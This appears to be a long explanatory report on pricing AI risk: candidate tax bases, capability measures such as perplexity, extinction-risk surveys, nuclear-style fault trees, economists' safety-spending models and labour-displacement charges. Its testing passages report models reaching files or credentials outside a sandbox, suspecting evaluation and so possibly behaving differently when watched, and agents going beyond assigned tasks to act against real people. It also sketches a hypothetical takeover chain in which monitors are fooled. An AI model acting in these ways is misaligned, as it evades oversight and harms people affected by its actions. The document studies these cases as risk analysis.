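A charge on compute or electricity requires a rule for what counts as AI use. Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity behind a search engine counts when search results later help to train a model. They also warn that companies may move their computing to places with lower taxes.

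Tokens measure how much a model is used, not how much it is trained. A token from a weak model counts the same as one from a powerful model, and developers decide how to split text into tokens. A company that switched to tokens twice as long would halve its bill without reducing the risk to anyone.

Revenue is the easiest tax base to audit because accountants already audit it. However, Anthropic had three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026, and the last scored well above its best public model. A system that no customer can buy earns nothing directly, so a revenue tax would miss it at a time when it may be the most capable system in the world.

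*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) proposed multiplying revenue by misalignment, meaning how far a system's effects depart from the "will of humanity". This is the only one of these units that would reward a developer for making a system safer without changing its size. But someone has to calculate the misalignment score. The paper represents humanity's will as a table of every person's considered preferences over possible futures. Turning that table into a single decision requires a rule for combining preferences, and the paper takes no firm position on which rule is right.

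Multiplying revenue by a misalignment score is also questionable. A company with $10 billion of revenue and a score of 0.01 would owe $100 million, while a start-up with $20 million of revenue and a score of 0.5 would owe $10 million. The start-up would owe a tenth as much even if its system were the one that could escape control.

Compute is the best of these units for a regulator to meter. But none of them has a stable relationship to danger, so charging for capability itself would be better, if anyone can measure it.

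### How well can anyone measure capability?

The best-established relationship in AI is between compute and prediction. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls as a power of compute:

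loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Training a language model with ten times as much compute lowers its loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, by about 11 percent. This pattern held over many orders of magnitude of compute, so developers could predict a large model's loss from the losses of smaller ones. It is the closest thing AI has to a physical law, but loss doesn't measure what a model can do.

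Researchers can test AI abilities directly, but tests become less useful as models approach the maximum score. Understanding AI, a newsletter, gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent. Companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

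METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses a measure without a fixed ceiling. It times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds in 50% of attempts. In 2025 METR reported that this "time horizon" had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, its Capabilities Index, which lets it compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

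Both trends have sped up. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, and METR's measure accelerated by 40 percent that October. A 40 percent acceleration would cut a doubling time of seven months to five. Growth then became less even. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview delivered roughly half a year's normal progress in two months.

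These measurements are good enough to compare models and show that progress is accelerating. They don't give a stable amount of capability per unit of compute, because the acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a shift towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks after pretraining and gets feedback.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a common yardstick. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's own measurements and argued that developers should compare models by perplexity. This is the loss in another form:

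perplexity = e^loss

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested limits based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A perplexity of 7 means that a model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then called for industry limits with safeguards before each step up.

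Perplexity has advantages over compute because it reflects better software and data as well as more hardware, and it is a single number that doesn't stop at 93 percent. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

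Loss doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. The table gives Anthropic's capability scores for four OpenAI models. The figures come from *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) and a Chinese news report, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | about the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
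| o3 | about the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |

A model's loss is an imperfect measure of its capability. A limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 sooner than o3, although o3 was more capable. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

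Kaplan also thinks that developers could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as strong. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce systems with unintended aims. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. A charge on low loss could therefore make AI more dangerous.

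Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of cheating. A model that can never produce the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it otherwise is. They think competent auditors would catch anything so crude. They worry more that companies would store up better training methods while a cap is in force, because progress could jump once someone broke or relaxed it. They support the proposal as a start, though they prefer other ways of slowing AI.

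Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much AI progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the frontier, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the same holds for closed models, which is far from certain, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

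Kaplan proposes tracking loss together with a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are better than any single number for deciding when to slow down, but using them to set a price again requires deciding how to weigh them against each other.

Even with a perfect capability score, a regulator would not know how dangerous an AI system was. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A regulator would have to predict both those abilities and the damage they might do.

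### Surveys of extinction risk

Researchers have no human extinctions to study, so they have asked people to estimate the probability. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) describes views ranging from near-certain disaster to the belief that both the fears and the hopes are greatly exaggerated. The forecasts it lists for when AI will be able to do all economically valuable work range from 2027 to 2047.

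The best-known surveys predate most of the recent acceleration. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15 percent of those they contacted. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Other respondents were asked about the chance of this happening because humans could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10 percent. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause such a disaster, so the narrower question should have produced the lower number.

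The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on shorter-range questions. They spent months forecasting and trying to persuade each other, but still disagreed at the end. In a later project, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The table gives the median answers from all three exercises. The last column shows each probability spread evenly over the period in the question.

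| Who answered | Outcome | Median | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 0.05% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.04% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.005% |
| Worried group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.3% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 0.002% |

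The worried group's median is about 170 times the sceptical group's, whereas the top of the very likely range for climate sensitivity is 2.5 times the bottom. The institute selected these two groups because they disagreed, so the gap between them is wider than the spread among experts in general. But even within the tournament, the experts' median was eight times the superforecasters'.

Part of the disagreement is about timing. When the institute asked both groups about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, their medians were close, at 40 percent for the worried group and 30 percent for the sceptics. Their forecasts would still lead to very different prices if later harm is discounted, because the sceptics expected most of the danger to come after 2100.

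One way to choose between forecasters is to check who has been right so far. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's short-range predictions. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This counts against forecasters who expected slow progress, but accuracy across all the short-range questions had no clear relationship to forecasters' estimates of extinction risk.

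The surveys also measure the total probability of disaster, while a corrective charge should reflect how much risk one more release adds. If the total is 5 percent and 100 releases contribute equally, each adds 0.05 percentage points. If ten of them contribute nearly all the risk in equal shares, each of those ten adds about 0.5 points. Researchers could instead ask experts how the risk would differ between two specified levels of capability. The answers would estimate added risk, though the experts would probably disagree just as much.

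### Why test results don't supply a constant

Laboratory counts of how often a system misbehaves change too quickly to serve as a constant, though they seem more solid than opinion. In one set of tests, Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment that a system is supposed to stay inside. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. A charge based on the older rate would have been more than twelve times too high for the newer model.

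The newer model is also more capable, so anyone who assumed that misbehaviour rises with capability would have predicted the wrong direction. That doesn't prove Mythos 5.2 is safer overall, because a more capable system may misbehave less often but do more damage when it does.

The tests may also understate misbehaviour, because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that when the institute examined an early version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model may consider this possibility without believing it or acting on it. But suppose a system misbehaves in 1 percent of cases when it suspects a test and in 10 percent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test 96 percent of the time in the laboratory, researchers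 will measure a misbehaviour rate of about 1.4 percent. If it suspects a test only 10 percent of the time in ordinary use, the real rate is 9.1 percent.

AI models may behave differently when they are being measured, a problem climate scientists don't have with the atmosphere. Even if we knew accurately how often models break out of their sandboxes, we could infer little about the risk of extinction, because extinction would require many further things to go wrong.

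### What nuclear engineers did without a record

The best case for an AI equivalent comes from nuclear power, where engineers estimated the risk of meltdowns before they had seen one at a large commercial reactor. In 1975 a US government study led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT broke accidents into sequences of smaller failures, such as a stuck valve or a pump without power. Engineers had failure records for many of these parts. The study used fault trees to combine those records into the probability that a whole safety system would fail, and event trees to multiply the probabilities along each sequence. It estimated one meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation.

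A similar calculation is possible for AI. Suppose a system has a 1 in 100 chance of trying to take over outside computers, its monitors have a 1 in 10 chance of missing the attempt, and engineers then have a 1 in 10 chance of failing to shut it down. If 1 in 1,000 such escapes leads to extinction, the total risk of extinction is 1 in 10 million. These numbers are invented, but a regulator can use this kind of calculation to see which safeguards matter and how much an improvement is worth. A company that halved the chance of its monitors failing would halve its charge.

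Evidence about the early steps already exists. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their assigned task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector. If companies had to report incidents and how many hours their systems ran, analysts could estimate rates for the first few branches of the tree. US nuclear regulators have used near misses in this way for decades.

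Nuclear analysts also developed structured expert judgement for branches without data. In a method by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts first answer test questions whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. The analysts then give more weight to the experts who were accurate and who judged their own uncertainty well. This is better than averaging all the experts' probabilities equally. But the tournament results on AI extinction are discouraging, because people who did well on short-range questions didn't agree more about the long-range risk.

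The nuclear record also shows how far off such estimates can be. By the mid-2020s, five large commercial reactors had melted down in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about five times the rate Rasmussen's team estimated in 1975, though the team had studied only two American designs. At Fukushima, one tsunami disabled the safety equipment of several reactors. Multiplying probabilities gives too low an answer when one cause can defeat several safeguards. In the AI example, if the same skill that fools the monitors also prevents a shutdown, the risk rises from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million.

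Estimating AI risk to within a factor of five would be a great success, since informed people's estimates differ by far more. The nuclear engineers could also learn from their mistakes, because meltdowns left survivors, wreckage and official inquiries.

### The weakest link

The absence of past extinctions is very weak evidence about the risk. If the annual chance were constant, four years without a disaster would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only an annual chance above 53 percent. AI systems also change so much from year to year that the safe years may not be comparable with the next one. Climate scientists can learn from ice ages because the same physics applied then, but there is no comparable record of advanced AI being built in the past.

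Developers can also raise or lower the parameter by changing how they train, test and guard their systems, whereas no emitter can lower the warming power of a tonne of carbon dioxide. A charge should fall when a company makes its system safer, so a variable parameter would be useful if a regulator could observe it. If the regulator cannot, a fixed charge per unit of capability gives companies no credit for safety work, while a variable charge rewards them for systems that look good in tests, even if they are no safer.

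The link from capability to catastrophe is the weakest. Estimates of the link from activity to capability are poor by the standards of physics, but researchers can improve them by building new tests and checking their forecasts against each new model. Incident reports can also improve estimates of the first steps from capability towards catastrophe. For the last step, from a system that has escaped control to the death of everyone, the only available number is a judgement. In the invented example, changing that judgement from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 multiplies the charge by 100, and no test or incident report could show which figure was right.

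## What prices have economists put on AI extinction risk?

Economists can calculate the implications of an assumed probability that AI will cause human extinction, though nobody can measure the actual probability. Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, has asked how much society should spend to reduce the risk, and how much risk it should accept in exchange for faster growth. Growiec and Prettner have studied both questions with a different model. None of them calculated what a developer should pay for a single decision, but their inputs are enough to attempt it.

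### How much should society spend on safety?

Jones first compares AI risk to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. If the risk from AI is at least that large, similar spending might be worthwhile. But there is little reason to think 4 percent was the best response to Covid, so Jones relies mainly on a model.

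In the model, society divides its income between consumption and safety for a fixed number of years, after which humanity either dies out or survives. The best division satisfies this condition:

safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is the worth of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones's deliberately low inputs are 0.01 for effectiveness, 1 percent for the risk and 180 years for the value of life. Multiplying them gives 1.8 percent.

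The full model lets effectiveness and risk change as spending rises. In the baseline, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction after ten years, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of that risk. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, cutting the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent. The 180 years fall to about 120, because the average person will be ten years older when the danger arrives and Jones discounts at 1 percent a year.

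With these inputs, society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year on safety for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. The table shows how the answer changes when one input changes.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
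| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Future generations count | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Only the last row gives any weight to people not yet born. It uses Jones's cautious allowance for them, which triples the value of survival. Spending rises by a factor of less than two, because each extra dollar removes less risk and costs more in lost consumption.

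Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn inputs, again ignoring future generations. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs, but zero in a third. With future generations included, the average rose to 18.4 percent and the share of runs with zero optimal spending fell to 15 percent. In August 2025 Jones presented the same results and called spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1 percent of US GDP, "straightforward to justify".

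Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar removes too little risk to be worth its cost. Jones gives a rough test for this:

share of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove × years × removable risk × value of life < 1

The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.5 percent × 120, or 3, so spending is worthwhile. If safety work were a fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. In the full model, with the other inputs at their baseline values, spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 0.24 percent.

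The survey forecasts of extinction risk fall on both sides of that cut-off. The AI researchers' median of 5 percent, spread evenly over a century, comes to 0.5 percent a decade, which justifies spending 8.3 percent of GDP. The superforecasters' median comes to only 0.05 percent a decade, which justifies no spending. The worried group's median would justify spending more than a quarter of GDP.

### How much risk would faster growth justify?

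The spending model assumes that AI development will go ahead. In an earlier paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked whether it should. Suppose AI would raise growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone when society adopts it. Society should accept the gamble if expected welfare is higher with AI than without it:

highest acceptable risk = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI)

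Jones values a year of life at six years of consumption. If the elasticity of marginal utility is 2 and the effective discount rate is 2 percent, expected welfare per person is about 325 years of today's consumption without AI and 342 with it. The highest acceptable extinction risk is therefore 4.9 percent. Even infinite consumption would raise welfare only to 350, because an extra dollar adds little to the well-being of someone already rich. If AI also halved the death rate, welfare would reach 458.

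| Elasticity of marginal utility | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In a simpler version, society decides how long to run a dangerous AI that adds 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk of extinction each year. With an elasticity of 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times as rich but carry a total extinction risk of one in three. With an elasticity of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, it should never start. *The AI Dilemma*, an extension of this work written for non-economists, includes the economic growth that would happen without AI and finds less reason to accept high risks.

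Growiec and Prettner reach much more cautious answers. Their central case assumes that growth reaches 30 percent a year, with a discount rate of 3 percent and an elasticity of 1.5. It implies that society should accept an immediate extinction risk of no more than 0.28 percent. If AI were certain to cause extinction later, society should accept AI only if extinction came at least 196 years after AI took over. The tolerable immediate risk falls to about 1 in 87,000 with an elasticity of 2, but rises to 45 percent with an elasticity of 1.

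Much of this caution comes from the utility constant, which sets the value of being alive relative to consumption. Growiec and Prettner's results match a starting consumption about 47,000 times the level at which life is worth nothing. At an elasticity of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six for Jones. Using Jones's value in the same calculation raises the central estimate of tolerable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. Growiec and Prettner varied growth, discounting and risk aversion widely, but not the utility constant.

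They also estimated that, with an elasticity of 1, society would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because consumption in this future grows by 30 percent a year, which would return people to their starting level in about seven years. The figure is therefore not a suitable safety budget for today's economy.

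All of these calculations treat adoption as a choice between now and never. As Jones notes, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) showed that it can be best to delay a transformative technology when its harms are irreversible. Suppose a system would bring Americans $5 trillion of benefits but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing them all, an expected loss of $3.4 trillion at $10 million a life. Releasing it now would have an expected net benefit of $1.6 trillion. If a year of testing forgoes $0.5 trillion of benefits but has an even chance of catching a fatal flaw, the expected net benefit of testing first is $2.8 trillion. There would be less reason to wait if people could undo the harm, since they could release the system and learn from the result.

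### The ordinary benefit-cost case

Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters, even if governments don't care about the distant future. They say democratic governments cannot use the prominent argument that catastrophe would destroy an enormous future, because it would justify imposing extreme sacrifices on people alive today.

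For example, if the value of a statistical life is $10 million, a programme that lowered every American's risk of death by 1 in 10,000 would be worth $1,000 to each of them. For 340 million people that is $340 billion, and the programme would pass a cost-benefit test if it cost less than that.

| Work | Question | Risk | Value of life | People not yet born | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, on spending | How much should society spend on safety? | 1% after ten years | 180 years of consumption for a remaining life | No weight in the baseline | 15.8% of GDP a year |
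| Jones, on growth | What risk would 10% growth justify? | The model solves for it | 6 years of consumption for a year of life | Included, with discounting | 4.9% at an elasticity of 2 |
| Growiec and Prettner | What risk would 30% growth justify? | The model solves for it | About 430 years of consumption for a year of life | Included, with discounting | 0.28% at an elasticity of 1.5 |
| Shulman and Thornley | Do ordinary tests support more spending? | Several kinds of catastrophe | As in standard cost-benefit analysis | Not needed for the argument | Much more than now |

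### A charge for one training run

The answers in the table are budgets or limits for a whole society. A corrective charge has to apply to one company's decision. Suppose a regulator concludes that a training run raises the probability of extinction by 1 in a million, a change small enough for a marginal price to work. Then:

charge = added probability × number of people × value of each life

The run causes 340 expected deaths among 340 million Americans. At $10 million per death, the charge is $3.4 billion. Counting all 8.2 billion people alive gives 8,200 expected deaths and a charge of $82 billion. If the regulator instead scales each country's VSL to its income, the worldwide charge is about $13 billion, because average world income is roughly 16 percent of the American level. Allowing for lower prices in poorer countries would raise that figure.

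The probability matters even more than the choice of whom to count. The table makes it 100 times smaller and 100 times larger.

| People counted | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, at $10 million | $34 million | $3.4 billion | $340 billion |
| Everyone, scaled to income | $130 million | $13 billion | $1.3 trillion |
| Everyone, at $10 million | $820 million | $82 billion | $8.2 trillion |

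A large developer could pay the charges in the left-hand column and carry on, but most of those in the right-hand column would work as a ban because no company could pay them. Experts disagree about the total risk by well over a factor of 100, and they could disagree even more about the effect of one training run. Jones's allowance for future generations would triple every figure.

The same dispute over whom to count arose with the social cost of carbon. A charge that counts only US deaths leaves out 96 percent of the expected deaths, so it understates the harm. Scaling the value of a life to income suits cases where people are buying their own safety, which they aren't doing here. Equity weights with an elasticity of 1 and US income as the reference give a charge of $82 billion, which is the better figure if an American company is paying.

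Even a rough charge would give the company a reason to reduce the risk. If the charge were $13 billion, a developer that could halve the added risk with $2 billion of extra testing would save a net $4.5 billion. Jones's spending model includes no such incentive because its single decision-maker already cares about everyone.

### Are the inputs only guesses?

Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, questions the survey probabilities and points out that AI risk is more speculative than Covid, which had a known death rate. Jones replies, in an interview with Gilson (2026), that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now", even if nobody can say exactly what it is. A risk of 1 percent would justify large spending, and 1 percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

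That reply works for someone who accepts a risk near 1 percent. The 10 million simulations do little to persuade anyone else, because Jones drew the risk uniformly from 0 to 2 percent, so only one run in 40 used a risk below the superforecasters' 0.05 percent a decade. The simulations show how the answer varies across Jones's assumptions, but they add no evidence about the risk.

A planner who distrusts every probability could choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible one, an approach Lashkari raises. With the survey forecasts, the planner would spend as if the worried group were right. The planner would not have to choose an average, but the most alarming forecast would determine the budget.

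Lashkari's slides also show conflicting evidence on the elasticity. In Jones's formula, an elasticity of 2 makes the value of life rise by about 2.2 percent when income rises by 1 percent. Studies of the VSL find a rise of only 0.5 to 1 percent, which implies an elasticity between 0.3 and 0.8. The growth model would then imply that almost any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds that conclusion "unappealing" and prefers values above 1, as do Growiec and Prettner, who cite direct estimates of risk aversion. The spending result is much less sensitive to the elasticity. Lowering it from 2 to 1 while keeping the value of life the same raises the baseline from 15.8 to about 18 percent of GDP.

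Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts that society should invest much more but doubts that people value extinction as the sum of individual deaths. To test this, she roughly estimates that the United States spent $3 billion to lower the risk of an asteroid collision fatal to its population by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. That saves about 4,100 expected lives at roughly $0.75 million each, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now. At the asteroid value per life, the US-only charge for the training run would fall from $3.4 billion to about $255 million.

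Low spending on asteroid defence is weak evidence that Americans care little about extinction. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60 percent wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's top priority. She suggests that spending is low because voters struggle to judge tiny probabilities and each country would like others to pay. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, offer another explanation: people who expect extinction become more impatient and so have less reason to invest in preventing it.

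### Do longer lives outweigh the risk?

The charge for the training run counts the harm but not the benefits. A developer already considers the benefits that customers pay for, so a regulator should subtract from the charge only the benefits that the developer can't get paid for. These could be large. At the 1 percent death rate in Jones's growth model, about 3.4 million Americans die each year. If a run's discoveries prevented one in 10,000 of those deaths in one year, they would save 340 lives, the same as the expected number of American deaths from a 1 in a million extinction risk.

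The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because people saved from disease are often old, while extinction kills everyone and prevents later births. But caring more about the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. In one of Jones's examples with infinite consumption and an elasticity of 2, cutting the effective discount rate from 2 to 0.55 percent lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI has no effect on death rates. If AI halves the death rate, the same cut of 1.45 percentage points raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because future people would also live longer and, with a fixed birth rate, there would be more of them.

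Growiec and Prettner reply that AI could also create new dangers, such as engineered pathogens, and that the extinction risk from AI is far larger than the other extinction risks it might remove. Their reply is stronger against a claim about asteroids and pandemics than against Jones's argument, in which the benefit comes from preventing ordinary deaths. Jones also gives a reason for caution, which is that his model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction like the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and many people think extinction is worse.

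Medical progress may not require the dangerous system. Jones lists focusing on narrow AI, such as AI for medical research, as a possible way to reduce the risk. If a safer system could make most of the same discoveries, the regulator should credit the dangerous one only with the extra lives it would save.

### Why a spending level is not a tax rate

Jones's 15.8 percent is the best amount for society to spend on safety, which depends on how well safety work reduces the risk, whereas a charge depends on how much harm a decision causes. Suppose no safety research can reduce the 1 percent risk. The best safety budget would then be zero, and so would a tax based on it, even though the expected loss would still be about 1.2 years of GDP. A charge based on that loss might persuade developers not to build the system, which would be the only effective precaution.

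Lashkari puts AI investment at about 1 percent of US GDP, so a tax on it would have to be about 1,580 percent to raise Jones's baseline budget. Lashkari also doubts that governments can separate safety spending from the pace of development, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also slow AI development.

Jones says that AI labs' actions have huge externalities and asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI, and spend the revenue on safety research. He doesn't present the spending share as a tax rate. If the training run with $3.4 billion in expected harm used 100,000 chips, a tax of $34,000 a chip would charge its developer for that harm. A rival that used the same number of chips at a tenth of the risk would also pay $3.4 billion, ten times the expected harm from its run.

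## How do gradual AI harms differ from extinction?

If AI permanently lowers everyone's consumption by 1 percent, and the discount rate is 1 percentage point above the growth rate, the loss is worth one year's consumption today, or about $19 trillion for the United States. A 0.56 percent chance of extinction is an equally large loss if only people alive today count and each life is worth 180 years of consumption, Jones's starting figure. With Jones's lower figure of 120 years, for a danger that arrives in ten years, the matching chance is 0.83 percent.

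This comparison treats future people inconsistently. The 1 percent loss goes on forever, and half of its cost comes more than 70 years from now, but the extinction figure leaves out everyone not yet born. The table corrects this by assuming that living people have 40 years left on average and by using Jones's cautious allowance for later generations, which triples the 180 years.

| Who counts | Cost of the 1 percent loss, in years of consumption | Equally costly chance of extinction |
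|---|---|---|
| Everyone for the gradual loss, only living people for extinction | 1 | 0.56% |
| Only living people for both | 0.33 | 0.18% |
| Everyone for both | 1 | 0.19% |

Either correction cuts the matching chance to about a third, so the 0.56 percent figure makes extinction look too cheap.

### What equal totals hide

A gradual loss can be reversed. If a government notices the 1 percent loss and repairs it after ten years, the total cost falls from a year's consumption to about a tenth of that. The loss would eventually show up in income statistics, whereas a 0.56 percent chance of extinction would leave nothing to measure in about 994 cases out of 1,000, and in the other six nobody would survive to repair the damage.

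Gradual harm also usually benefits some people. Suppose AI earns shareholders an extra $300 billion a year and costs workers $200 billion. A $200 billion tax on the gains could repay the workers and still leave the shareholders $100 billion better off. A government might never collect that tax, but extinction rules out any such transfer.

Equity weights can account for who bears a gradual loss. If the whole 1 percent loss falls on the poorest tenth, who consume a quarter of the average, they lose 40 percent of their consumption. With an elasticity of marginal utility of 1, each dollar they lose counts four times as much as a dollar lost by someone with average consumption. Equity weights can also change the dollar total for extinction, but they can't guide transfers afterwards.

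### Displaced workers

For jobs, the nearest equivalent of a tonne of carbon dioxide is one displaced worker, and the damage is the income that worker loses. If she earns $15,000 a year less for ten years, the loss is worth about $135,000 at a 2 percent discount rate. If her income recovers after two years, the loss is worth about $29,000.

Recent studies measure jobs better than they measure this loss. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used US payroll records through September 2025 and found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while experienced workers kept their jobs. But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in US graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after adding people who wanted a job but didn't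 count as unemployed.

French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 paper by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

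These findings can all be true at once. A graduate who would have become a programmer may be working in a shop, so she is missing from the exposed occupation but isn't unemployed. A regulator would need to know her loss, which is the difference in pay over her career.

Even with that number, lost wages are not automatically an externality, because the employer or its customers gain much of what the worker loses. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, identify a different cost. Workers are also customers, so a firm that lays off staff reduces its rivals' sales as well as its own. In their model, the corrective charge is:

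charge per automated job = wage × share spent on the industry's products × share of income not replaced × (1 − 1/N)

N is the number of equal-sized firms in the industry. Suppose a job pays $50,000, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and a displaced worker replaces 30 percent of her lost wages. Automating the job then costs the industry $17,500 in sales. If N is 10, the firm that automates bears $1,750 of this loss, so the charge is the remaining $15,750. A monopolist would owe nothing, because it bears the whole loss.

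If AI can do the job for $15,000 and there are very many firms, they automate twice as many jobs as would maximize their combined profits. A universal basic income or a tax on profits wouldn't change this, because neither affects the gain from automating one more job. Retraining displaced workers would reduce this excess automation. If those workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be to subsidize automation instead of charging for it.

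The size of the charge depends heavily on where workers and owners spend their money. Few industries receive half of their own workers' spending, and if an industry receives only 5 percent, the charge falls to $1,575. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model with one industry understates the problem, because layoffs also reduce spending in other industries. But owners and customers who gain from automation also spend money in other industries, and a central bank can cut interest rates when total demand falls. Falling profits alongside mass layoffs would be a clear sign of the problem. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas present their result as a structural vulnerability rather than a present crisis.

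Their charge also ignores the worker's own loss, $35,000 a year in the example. They set it to maximize firms' profits, as the most conservative case for intervention. A government that cared about workers would charge more.

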